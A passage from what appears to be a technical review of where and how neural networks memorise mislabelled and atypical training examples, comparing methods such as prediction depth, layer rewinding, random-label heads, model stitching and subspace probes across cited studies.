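A different feature of the formulas could be part of the explanation. Yunis computes the shares from singular values, while Loftus uses eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values and so give large values more weight. For example, a matrix with singular values of 4 and nine 1s has higher entropy than one with five 1s and five zeros by Yunis's formula (2.14 against 1.61), but lower entropy by Loftus's (1.44 against 1.61). We cannot rule this out without the full list of singular values for Loftus's first layer.

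Training length looks less important. Loftus's networks still differed when he compared them at the same training loss, so the result doesn't simply reflect how well each had fitted its labels. Yunis kept the learning rate constant to avoid a similar confound, and the fully connected networks reached zero error on both kinds of labels, though the LSTM did not completely fit its random labels. Weight decay could matter if the two works used different amounts, because Yunis shows that it lowers effective rank. Settling the question would require applying both formulas to every layer of the same pair of networks.

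Even in the right layer, effective rank is a limited guide to generalisation. Loftus trained the MNIST network at 21 levels of label noise and tried to predict test accuracy from the weights between the first two hidden layers. Effective rank explained 75% of the variation, and a measure of how slowly the largest eigenvalues tail off explained 98%. On CIFAR-10, a version of the second measure calibrated with artificial noise also estimated the share of real human labelling mistakes. Its error was 3% when about 9% of the labels were wrong and 9% when about 40% were. But across 180 combinations of training settings with clean labels, the two measures explained only 9% and 17% of the variation in test accuracy.

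## Which layers hold the memorised examples?

Several earlier comparisons suggest that networks memorise in their later layers. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson and colleagues recovered much of the lost test accuracy by rewinding one late layer, and Collins and colleagues saw the effects of corrupted labels mainly after the sixth of eleven layers. But in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) concluded that memorisation depends on a few units scattered over many layers, and that the last layers are usually not the important ones. Much of the conflict arises because the two sides used tests that measure different things.

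### One mislabelled image, three answers

Suppose a network with three layers of three units has to fit one ship that carries the label "frog". These invented activations show one way to do it:

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ships | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Frogs | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Ship labelled "frog" | 1 0 0.1 | 1 0 0.5 | 0 1 0 |

In layer 1, the third unit responds weakly to some peculiarity of the mislabelled image. Layer 2 multiplies this response by five. Layer 3 subtracts twice the result from the first unit and adds the same amount to the second, which changes the classification from ship to frog.

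A probe can pick out the mislabelled image in layers 1 and 2, but not in layer 3, where its representation looks exactly like a frog's. The image's nearest neighbours are ships in the first two layers, and the geometry changes only in layer 3. Yet the network needs weights in all three layers to answer "frog". Setting the third unit to zero in layer 1 or layer 2 brings back the answer "ship", and so does removing its connections to layer 3. Depending on the test, one could therefore place the memorisation in the first two layers, in layer 3 or in all three.

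### Where the neighbours change

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took an image and, at a series of layers, found the 30 training images with the most similar activations. They used the most common class among those 30 as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every layer's prediction matches the network's final prediction. For example, if the layer predictions for a mislabelled ship are ship, ship, ship, frog, frog, frog, and the network's final prediction is frog, the prediction depth is 4.

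They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. In the earlier layers, the votes tended to put mislabelled images in their true classes, and only later did they switch to the given labels. If a ship is mislabelled "frog" and all 30 of its neighbours are ships, about 19 of them carry the label "ship" and only about one carries "frog", so the vote can hardly switch to "frog" until the image has moved in among the frogs. Prediction depth shows where that move is complete, like layer 3 in the toy network, but not where it begins or which weights cause it.

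Correctly labelled images that look confusing also have a high prediction depth, so a high depth does not by itself identify a wrong label. The training method affects prediction depth too. When Baldock and colleagues changed the loss and the optimisation method so that training no longer encouraged confident answers, the network grouped its training images by class only in the last few layers.

### Resetting and retraining layers

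Maini and colleagues asked which weights a network needs to reproduce wrong labels. They changed 10% of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong class. They used two ResNets and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

They first examined gradients in a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to each layer's gradient as the correctly labelled ones, which were nine times as numerous, and no layer stood out. The two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time between passes 10 and 30. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson also describe clean and noisy examples competing over the first-layer weights of a two-layer network (*On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*).

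This is weak evidence about where the network stores memorised examples. If two groups make up the training set and the total gradient is much smaller than either group's contribution, the two contributions must be about equal in size and opposite in direction. Maini and colleagues report that the total was this small, so the same pattern could appear in every layer regardless of where the network stored the wrong labels.

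Rewinding single layers gives better evidence. During training, the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until about the 30th pass. Yet rewinding one of a finished network's final layers to an earlier pass had little effect on its accuracy on the mislabelled images. The layers that did affect this accuracy were at different depths in the three architectures, and they also affected accuracy on correctly labelled images.

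This seems to contradict the rewinding result from Stephenson and colleagues, but they measured accuracy on test images, in networks trained with half the labels redrawn. Rewinding a layer could improve accuracy on new images while the network still predicts the wrong labels it learned for the mislabelled training images. Nobody has settled this by measuring accuracy on both sets of images in the same networks at both noise levels.

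In the retraining test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of the ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer was not retrained on them. This can happen with a late layer if the earlier layers already represent a ship mislabelled as a frog much as they represent real frogs. A new layer that learns to recognise frogs will then classify the ship as one too.

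If the network reproduces the wrong labels in this test, the other layers hold enough information to do so. Failure is weaker evidence, because retraining may have found different weights that suit the correctly labelled images equally well. For example, when layer 5 of the MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% but ended below 10%. The test also can't distinguish a layer that stores nothing from one whose contents are duplicated elsewhere.

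### A few units per image

Maini and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of units whose removal changes the network's answer for one image. Their search, which again treats each convolutional filter as one unit, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss on the chosen image, using noisy copies of it, and subtract the average loss on a random batch of training images.
2. Use the gradient of this difference to find the unit whose removal should hurt the chosen image most and the other images least.
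3. Set that unit's output to zero.
4. Stop if the network's answer for the image has changed. Otherwise, start again.

The noisy copies keep the search from relying on small, accidental sensitivities to particular pixels. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the search had to remove an average of 5.1 units to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing fewer than ten units was enough for over 90% of the mislabelled images. The units were spread across many layers, in a similar way for both kinds of image.

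The count detects wrong labels fairly well. A randomly chosen mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 89% of the time. Two older methods, based on how late a network learns an example and how soon it forgets it, scored 87% and 93%.

It is less clear that five units store the wrong label, because the network's prediction for a mislabelled image may simply be easier to change. Baldock and colleagues found that test images with a higher prediction depth tended to lie closer to the boundary between classes (the correlation between depth and estimated distance was −0.69). Mislabelled training images also have a high prediction depth, so they may lie close to a boundary too. Maini and colleagues add that accuracy on the rest of the training set was 10% higher after removing the units for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a correctly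 labelled one. However, this may be because the search removed only a third as many units for the mislabelled image.

### Confining memorisation to chosen units

Maini and colleagues devised example-tied dropout to control where a network memorises. In each layer, a fixed share of the units stays on throughout training. Each training image also gets a small set of the remaining units, which switch on only when the network trains on that image. The network can easily store anything peculiar to the image in these units, because few other images affect them. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific units.

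The table gives a ResNet-9's accuracy in per cent before and after this step. For mislabelled images, "accuracy" means reproducing the wrong label.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

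After the step, the network retains almost nothing of the wrong labels. It still misclassifies 17.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. If it misclassified the mislabelled images equally often and kept no trace of their given labels, one mistake in nine would match the given label by chance, which is 1.9% of the images. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The measured values are only slightly higher, at 3.1% for CIFAR-10, 0.1% for MNIST and 1.4% for SVHN.

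Most of the correctly labelled images that the CIFAR-10 network lost were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled in the original dataset. Keeping more units permanently on preserved more of these images but also left more of the wrong labels in place. At the smaller of two allowances of units per image, increasing the share of permanently-on units from 10% to 60% raised accuracy from 84.2% to 93.0% on correctly labelled images and from 2.9% to 4.9% on mislabelled ones.

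This experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen units in every layer and that the remaining units can still generalise, but not that ordinary training produces this division. Networks with standard dropout, or with the same share of their weights left after pruning, still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels, and they had no designated units to remove.

### Reading random labels from a layer

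Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much information about individual images a simple classifier can extract from a layer. They gave every training image a second, random label that stayed fixed throughout training. They trained the network on the true labels as usual, and trained a second output layer, or head, to predict the random labels from the activations of a chosen layer. The random labels affected only the head's weights.

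On ImageNet, the researchers randomly assigned 100,000 different labels to 1.28 million images, so about 13 images shared each label and guessing would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end of training, a prediction head on the last hidden layer of a vision transformer got about 70% of these labels right. The researchers also attached a head after each of the 12 blocks. The head after the first block got almost no labels right, and the heads after later blocks did much better.

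With 768 activations per image, the head has about 77 million weights, so Becker and colleagues tested whether it did the memorising itself. They froze the network at different points in training and fitted a new head each time. The head fitted to the untrained network failed, although it had the same number of weights and the same training as the others. The head's size still matters. On CIFAR-100, a head that was too small could fit random labels only for a reduced training set, so 70% is not a fixed property of the layer.

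The first block's complete output has a low score, but it contains at least as much information about each image as any later block's, because each block computes its output from the output of the block before. The rise with depth must therefore mean that the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract, or that it collects in the part of the output that the head receives. The score does not always rise steadily with depth. In RoBERTa, a language model that classified questions by topic, it peaked at the seventh of 12 layers.

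The 70% shows that the last hidden layer keeps images distinct enough for a linear classifier to fit arbitrary labels to most of them. It doesn't measure what the network had memorised in order to classify images, because the random labels never affected the network. A useful control would be to fit a new head to random labels for held-out images. If it did equally well, that would mean the layer represents all images in detail, whether or not the network trained on them.

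Becker and colleagues tested whether a network uses this information by removing it, using a penalty that changed the network's features whenever the head succeeded. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, the penalty reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images while accuracy on the others stayed high. This suggests that networks use this information to fit wrong labels. But in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100's true labels, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance while training accuracy stayed above 99.9%, so that network could fit its training labels without keeping individual images readable in the last hidden layer.

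When the researchers applied the penalty only to the last block of the ImageNet network, the head's score fell in that block and the two before it, but rose in blocks 2 to 6. The layers where a classifier can read information about individual images therefore depend partly on what the training objective penalises.

### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network's late layers can use the output of another's early layers. The experimenter freezes the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, then trains a small linear layer between them to convert A's activations into suitable inputs for B. If the combined network is accurate, A's early layers provide the information that B's late layers use.

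*Understanding Memorization using Representation Similarity Analysis and Model Stitching* (NeurIPS workshop, 2024) used stitching and the similarity score CKA on networks trained with different amounts of label noise. It reports support for some of the earlier findings and gives guidance on using stitching to compare a memorising network with one that generalises well.

*Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2026) compares networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on correct labels, using four convolutional networks and three datasets. Removing the effects of label noise from the early layers drastically reduced memorisation and made the later layers work more like those of the clean network. A network with noisy early layers and clean later layers could not memorise perfectly, which the researchers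 take as a sign that deeper layers dominate memorisation.

These results suggest that full memorisation needs both early and late layers. If the late layers held the wrong labels by themselves, clean early layers would not have made such a difference. This fits the toy network, where the early layers detect the peculiarity and the last layer uses it.

Stitching also has weaknesses. The layer that joins the two networks is trained, and the random-label heads show that a single layer can fit many arbitrary labels if it is large enough. Experimenters should therefore keep the stitching layer small or train it only on clean labels. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, add that two networks can reach the same answers from very different information, so a successful stitch does not show that two layers represent the same things.

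Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether several of these methods could find the layers that hold memorised examples. They trained 12-layer language models on two tasks at once, and let the task with wrong labels change only two of the layers, so they knew which layers were correct. Retraining layers on clean examples, and swapping them with layers from a clean network, almost always picked a correct layer first. Gradients and probes did so only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the test favoured swapping and retraining, which work layer by layer, as the training setup did.

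When the wrong labels could affect every layer, probes that predicted whether an example was mislabelled placed memorisation deeper than swapping and retraining did. Changing one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation, and in the two cases that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, undoing all of it required changing seven to ten layers. They suggest that each layer moves a mislabelled example a little further towards its given label, and that intervening works best before the example has moved far. A probe scores highest after these shifts have added up, but swapping an early layer can stop them near the start, so the two methods can locate memorisation at different depths in the same network.

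### Mislabelled and atypical examples

Most of these experiments use wrong labels because a network can reproduce them reliably only by memorising. In ordinary data, networks also memorise correctly labelled but atypical examples, such as an ostrich among small garden birds. An example usually counts as memorised if networks classify it correctly only when it was in their training set.

Baldock and colleagues separate the two kinds by measuring prediction depth twice, once when an image is in the training set and once when it is held out:

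| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of image | CIFAR-10 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class, or mislabelled | Birds in flight against blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous either way | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

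A mislabelled image is easy to classify when held out of training, but the predicted class doesn't match its label. An ostrich is hard to classify when held out, but easy to connect with other birds once its label is available in training. Using high prediction depth in training to find memorised examples would therefore identify many mislabelled images but miss the ostriches.

For held-out images like the ostriches, the early layers often favour the right class, while later layers favour a wrong one. For 100 such images, Baldock and colleagues replaced the network's answer with the neighbours' vote at layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. Late layers can therefore make predictions worse even without any wrong labels, though these images were chosen because they showed the pattern most strongly.

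Maini and colleagues repeated their layer tests with atypical images that networks usually got wrong when trained without them. Rewinding again pointed to several layers. In the retraining test, each layer could be retrained on typical images alone, and the network still classified 100% of the atypical ones correctly. This is weaker evidence of stored information than the same result with wrong labels, because the atypical images are correctly labelled, and what a retrained layer learns from typical birds can help the network classify an atypical one.

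Readable information is not a good measure of this kind of memorisation. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between how often a head predicted an image's random label and how much networks needed that image in training to classify it correctly. Repeated estimates of the head's score for each image correlated at about 0.9, so noise does not explain the weak relationship. A typical picture of an apple can be easy to tell apart from every other picture even if a network would classify it correctly without training on it.

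Comparing networks trained with and without an image also works when there are no labels at all. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied networks that learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar activations to altered copies of the same photograph. Let d₁ be the distance between the activations for two altered copies in a network that trained on the image, and d₀ the distance in one that did not. The memorisation score is

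(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁).

The score is 0 if training on the image made no difference, and 0.5 if d₀ is three times d₁. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average score rose from 0.091 after the first convolutional layer to 0.308 after the eighth, and each layer after the first added 0.027 to 0.034. One could take these numbers as evidence that deep layers memorise most, because their scores are highest, or that memorisation is spread almost evenly, because each layer adds about the same amount.

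Memorisation scores for the 50 most memorised images, which tend to be atypical, also rose at every convolutional layer and reached 0.817 after the eighth, compared with 0.073 for the 50 least memorised. But the most memorised images varied by layer. When Wang and colleagues listed the top 100 for each layer, the lists for layers 7 and 8 shared 94 images, while those for layers 1 and 8 shared only 16.

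## Can a memorising network still hold useful representations?

Several of the diagnostics so far treat poor separation of the true classes as a sign of memorisation. They would fail if a network could fit random labels and still separate dogs from ships in its hidden layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) found that networks trained on corrupted labels often do this.

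Ketha and Ramaswamy contrast their finding with a remark by Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" with random labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy take this as a reason not to probe memorising networks. But the remark comes from a passage about layers with too many units. The first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, and a probe with that many inputs could fit almost any labels. Alain and Bengio mention the random-label experiment as an example of such overfitting and recommend giving the probe fewer inputs. They seem to have worried that the probe itself would memorise, whatever network it was applied to. Scoring the probe on held-out images guards against this.

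### Classifying by angle

Ketha and Ramaswamy's main probe is the minimum-angle subspace classifier. It describes each class by a set of directions in a layer's activations, and assigns an input to the class whose directions fit it best. For one layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the frozen network and group their activations by given label.
2. Add the negative of every activation vector to its group, which centres the group on zero.
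3. Use PCA to find the directions in which each group varies most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of its variation. These directions span the subspace for that class.
4. For a new image, find the point in each subspace that lies closest to the image's activations, and measure the angle between the activations and that point.
5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

Suppose a layer has two units and we keep only one direction per class, so that each subspace is a line through zero. One training image in four has the wrong label:

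| Given label | Correctly labelled images | Mislabelled image |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | (3, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | (0, 2), a frog |
| Frog | (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, 2) | (2, 0), a ship |

In the "ship" group, the squared activations add up to 17 for the first unit and 4 for the second. The group therefore varies most along the first unit's axis, which becomes the line for ships. The second unit's axis becomes the line for frogs. The mislabelled images did not move either line. A new ship with activations (4, 1) makes an angle of 14° with the ship line and 76° with the frog line, so the classifier labels it correctly.

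This example would not work if we kept 99% of the variation, because both subspaces would fill the whole plane and every angle would be zero. Real layers have many more directions, but the number kept still matters. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Ketha and Ramaswamy often got better results by keeping fewer directions, sometimes only one.

The true classes can dominate the subspaces even when most labels are wrong. With ten equally common classes and a corruption degree of 80%, about 28% of the images labelled "ship" show ships, while each of the other nine classes contributes about 8%. At 100% corruption, no class dominates.

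### Accuracy on corrupted and random labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight combinations of network and dataset at several corruption degrees, with three training runs each. The classifier used the same images and given labels that the network was trained on. At corruption degrees from 20% to 80%, it beat the network's own test accuracy in at least one layer in every case except ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 20%, where it fell short by 0.28 percentage points.

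At 80% corruption, the classifier scored over 80% on MNIST, while the network scored 34% according to the paper's text and 32.09% according to its table of averages. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were about 75% and 25%. These are the averages for five of the eight combinations, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Network's own accuracy | Classifier, best layer | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
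| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 160 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6 | 73.9 | 48.3 | 189 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 23.9 | 119 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 45 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 14 |

Ketha and Ramaswamy report how much the classifier outperformed a network as a percentage, which is the relative gain in the last column. A 45% gain on CIFAR-100 means between one and two more correct answers per hundred images. They also picked the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the classifier's results.

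In a second experiment, they built the subspaces from the training images' true labels. With networks trained on fully random labels, the classifier reached 95% test accuracy on MNIST, 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 10%, 10% and 1%. The Fashion-MNIST network had fitted only 83% of its random labels. The scores in the table come from the given-label classifier and measure what one could recover from the network and its training data alone. The true-label classifier uses information that the network never had, so its scores measure only how easily a new classifier can separate the true classes in that layer.

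### How much did training add?

Untrained layers can separate classes too, as the MNIST projections showed. Alain and Bengio found that passing MNIST pixels through a network with random weights cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the subspace classifier on raw pixels and on untrained networks. The classifier was often more accurate on the later layers of trained networks than on the pixels. For example, with 40% corruption, it reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 using a fully connected network trained with the Adam optimiser, which was better than using the pixels in both cases.

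At corruption degrees above 20%, the classifier was more accurate on an untrained network's layers than the trained network was in its own predictions. The classifier outperforming a trained network's predictions is therefore only weak evidence that training made the network's layers more useful.

Applying the classifier to the same network before and after training is more informative. With subspaces built from the given labels, the classifier usually did better on the trained network in at least one layer, but not on MNIST or Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, nor on Fashion-MNIST at 100%. The MNIST exception matters because the jump from 32% to 83% is one of the paper's most striking results, yet the classifier did at least as well on the untrained network. With subspaces built from the true labels, it did better on the trained network in at least one layer for every design tested. The evidence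 that training adds something useful is therefore stronger for the true-label version of the classifier.

Ketha and Ramaswamy tried five other probes, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and nearest neighbours, and found broadly similar accuracy, with no probe consistently best. The classifier's particular geometry therefore doesn't explain the results. The nearest-class-centre rule, which needed the least computation, generally did best on the convolutional networks.

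The early-stopped network is a stricter baseline for the classifier than the fully trained network. On MNIST, the network's test accuracy peaked above 90% even at 80% corruption. The classifier reached 83% at the end of training, recovering most but not all of the accuracy the network had lost. On CIFAR-100, the classifier beat the early-stopped network at corruption degrees below 60%.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the classifier's accuracy through training. In most designs, it rose with the network's own test accuracy until the latter peaked. The network's accuracy then fell sharply, while the classifier's accuracy in the best layers fell less and levelled off.

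In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, at higher corruption degrees the classifier on some early layers of the untrained network already beat the best test accuracy the network reached during training. On the earliest layer, the classifier's accuracy then barely changed as training went on. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this may be because these layers have 16,384 units. The classifier did about as well on the earliest layer before training, so for that layer, at least, it would be wrong to say that the network learned useful features and kept them through memorisation.

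### Good layers with a bad output

If a late layer separates the true classes but the network still predicts badly, replacing the output weights should help. In their follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy designed a linear probe for the last hidden layer and replaced the output weights with those of the probe. This improved test accuracy in many cases without further training. In those cases, the last hidden layer already held the information in a form that the output layer could have used.

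They also tried using the subspace classifier to correct the training labels. They relabelled every training image with the prediction from the best layer, then trained the network for up to 30 more passes on the new labels. This improved several networks considerably, especially at high corruption, but barely helped others. They chose the layer using a fifth of the test images with their true labels, so the procedure needs some reliable labels.

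At 80% corruption, relabelling the training images reduced the number of wrong labels by 71% for the convolutional network on MNIST but by only 8% for the fully connected one, even though the classifier for the fully connected network got over 80% of the test images right. One possible reason is that the network had moved its mislabelled training images towards their given labels, as Stephenson and colleagues saw in late layers, while new images of the same digits stayed mostly together. Ketha and Ramaswamy leave this discrepancy between training and test images for future work.

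A network's output can be badly wrong even when the layer before it is nearly right. In an earlier study, *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find the largest number of links attached to any node in a graph. They added random noise averaging 10 to every training label. A network that fits these labels will tend to predict about 10 too many, which gives it a large test error. But when the network's structure suited the task, the main direction of variation in its hidden layer still varied almost linearly with the true answer. Refitting the output on a few clean labels can remove this kind of error.

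These noisy labels still contained the true answer, so the network was not strictly memorising. Li and colleagues argue more generally that the usefulness of a hidden layer after noisy training depends on how easily the architecture can learn the task compared with the noise. Two networks trained on the same corrupted labels could therefore differ in how well they separate the true classes just because one architecture suits the task better.

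### Reading random labels from a learning network

Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained networks on true labels, then shuffled the labels and built the subspaces from the shuffled labels. They checked how many of the shuffled labels the classifier could reproduce for the training images.

At 80% corruption on a ten-class dataset, a network that always predicts the true class matches about 28% of the shuffled labels. On MNIST, the classifier matched only 3% more of the shuffled labels than the network did, in relative terms. On CIFAR-100, where about a fifth of the labels stay correct, it matched almost five times as many as the network, or nearly all of them. The classifier also matched most of the shuffled labels on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

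Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that networks that generalise well may have layers that make memorisation harder, but the classifier's capacity could explain part of the pattern. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 training images per class, and AlexNet has layers with 4,096 units. Any 500 activation vectors lie in a subspace of at most 500 dimensions, so a subspace that keeps 99% of their variation passes very close to most of them. A training image would then make a tiny angle with the subspace for its shuffled label, whatever the network had learned. Alain and Bengio worried about this overfitting, which appears here because the test uses the training images. On MNIST, with about 6,000 images per class and at most 2,048 units per layer, the classifier cannot fit every image this way.

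The random-label heads in the previous section support the same conclusion by another method. Researchers can read random labels from a learning network and true labels from a memorising one, so being able to read either kind of label from a layer does not show which kind of network it belongs to.

### What early layers learn from random labels

Graziani and colleagues found ordinary visual features in the early layers of a memorising network. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) later worked out part of what the first layer picks up, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*

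Suppose each input has two pixels that are usually about equally bright. The data varies most along the direction (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, and least along (1, −1). After training on random labels, the weights of the first layer's units vary by different amounts along these same two directions. Maennel and colleagues proved that this alignment holds on average for data that follows a bell curve centred on zero. There is no preferred direction in the starting weights or the random labels, so the only directions that can stand out in the trained weights are those that already stand out in the data.

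As the data's variation along an axis increased, the weights' variation along it first rose and then fell. Maennel and colleagues think that training is faster along directions in which the data varies more, but that it suppresses the directions with the most variation because they would otherwise dominate the rest.

The same alignment appeared on CIFAR-10 with both random and true labels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about what the whole image shows, so even true labels are close to random at that scale. First-layer filters that match the statistics of natural images therefore don't indicate that a network is learning rather than memorising.

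To see whether this helps later training, Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with either true or random labels. Training on random labels makes the weights larger, which can itself speed up later training, so they scaled the weights back to their starting size before the second round. In some settings, the network still fitted the second set of images faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

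The alignment explains most of this head start, at least in a small network. Random first-layer filters with the same pattern of variation as the trained ones gave almost the same speed-up. In a network with three convolutional layers, the researchers also calculated suitable filters directly from the images, without training on random labels. After 100 updates with true labels, this network had a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% for an ordinary random start. After 1,000 updates, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

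In other settings, training on random labels slowed later training. The slower case differed from the faster one in the size of the starting weights and the number of random classes. In the slower case, many units in the network's late layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to most images as soon as later training began. They also stopped learning from those images, so the network lost part of its capacity. Making the layers wider reduced the problem. Even in the faster case, the benefit was only in speed, because the final test accuracy on true labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch.

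### Random labels with altered copies

Most networks in ordinary use train with data augmentation, which alters every image afresh on each pass, for example by cropping it, mirroring it or changing its colours. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out because it gives the network a weak form of supervision. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained with augmentation on fully random labels.

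They split each network into an encoder, such as a ResNet-18 without its output layer, and a small projector that turns the encoder's output into class scores. Each image kept the same random label in all its altered copies. After training, they classified test images by their 20 nearest neighbours among the training images' encoder outputs, using true labels. The table gives the accuracy for ResNet-18 in per cent:

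| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

All the trained networks in the table fitted their unaltered training images perfectly. Anagnostidis and colleagues call memorisation "benign" if the encoder separates the true classes better after training than before, and "malign" otherwise. By this definition, memorising random labels was malign without augmentation and benign with it.

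Anagnostidis and colleagues' result without augmentation seems to conflict with Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that training improved at least one layer when they used true-label subspaces. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on random labels lowered the nearest-neighbour score at every depth measured, from a slight drop in the earliest layers to a collapse in the latest. The two papers used different probes, which accounts for part of the gap. On the trained encoder, a linear probe scored 29.8% and nearest neighbours scored 12.4%, but the linear probe scored 43.8% on the untrained encoder. Ketha and Ramaswamy also report no ResNet-18 trained on fully random labels. Whether random labels improve or damage a layer therefore seems to depend on the network, dataset and depth.

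With augmentation, the true classes stayed well separated throughout the encoder, and nearest neighbours could not recover the random labels from any of its layers. In the projector, nearest neighbours could recover the random labels, but the true classes became unrecoverable. Training also took much longer. Neither the training loss nor the encoder's score improved for about 3,000 passes, and then both improved rapidly.

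Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. They made a fixed number of altered copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, until the network could not fit them within 980,000 updates. When all copies of an image shared one random label, the encoder separated the true classes better as the number of copies grew. A network that cannot store every copy separately has to rely on features the copies share, and many of the features that survive cropping and recolouring also help to recognise the object.

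The paper measures how strongly a network responds to alterations of an image by dividing the average distance between its representations of two altered copies of an image by the average distance between its representations of different images. The ratio is 0 if the network ignores the alterations completely. It was 0.867 before training, 0.989 after training on random labels and 0.680 after training on random labels with augmentation, almost the same as the 0.691 for true labels with augmentation.

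Another experiment shows that the copies have to resemble one another. Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave each one 50 "copies" that were other photographs from the same true class, rather than altered versions of the image. The encoder scored 82.73% with true labels but only 12.41% with random labels, even though all the photographs in a set shared a label. With ordinary altered copies of the same 1,000 images, it scored 54.7% on random labels. Different photographs of ships have too little in common for the network to treat them as one item, so it could fit the random labels only by storing each photograph separately.

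Augmentation can therefore make a memorising network look like a learning one. On CIFAR-10, the encoder trained on random labels with augmentation scored 76.2% on held-out images, close to the 83.6% scored by a network trained on true labels without augmentation. Anyone who measured class separation only in the encoder could wrongly conclude that the network had learned from its labels. It had instead learned from the augmented copies of the images and stored the labels in the projector.

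## Do the differences appear in language and diffusion models?

Most of the networks discussed so far were classifiers, whose training labels an experimenter can randomise. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images so that they can generate new ones, and most language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Neither task needs class labels. A large model of either kind also memorises some of its training data while generalising from the rest, so there is no separate memorising network to compare it with. Researchers instead compare small models trained on different amounts of data, or compare examples one model has memorised with examples it has not.

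Comparing memorised examples with unmemorised ones gives weaker evidence than comparing twin networks, which train on the same inputs. The passages a language model can recite may contain more common words or more computer code than those it can't, and either difference could change the hidden-layer representations without any memorisation.

### From examples to features in a toy autoencoder

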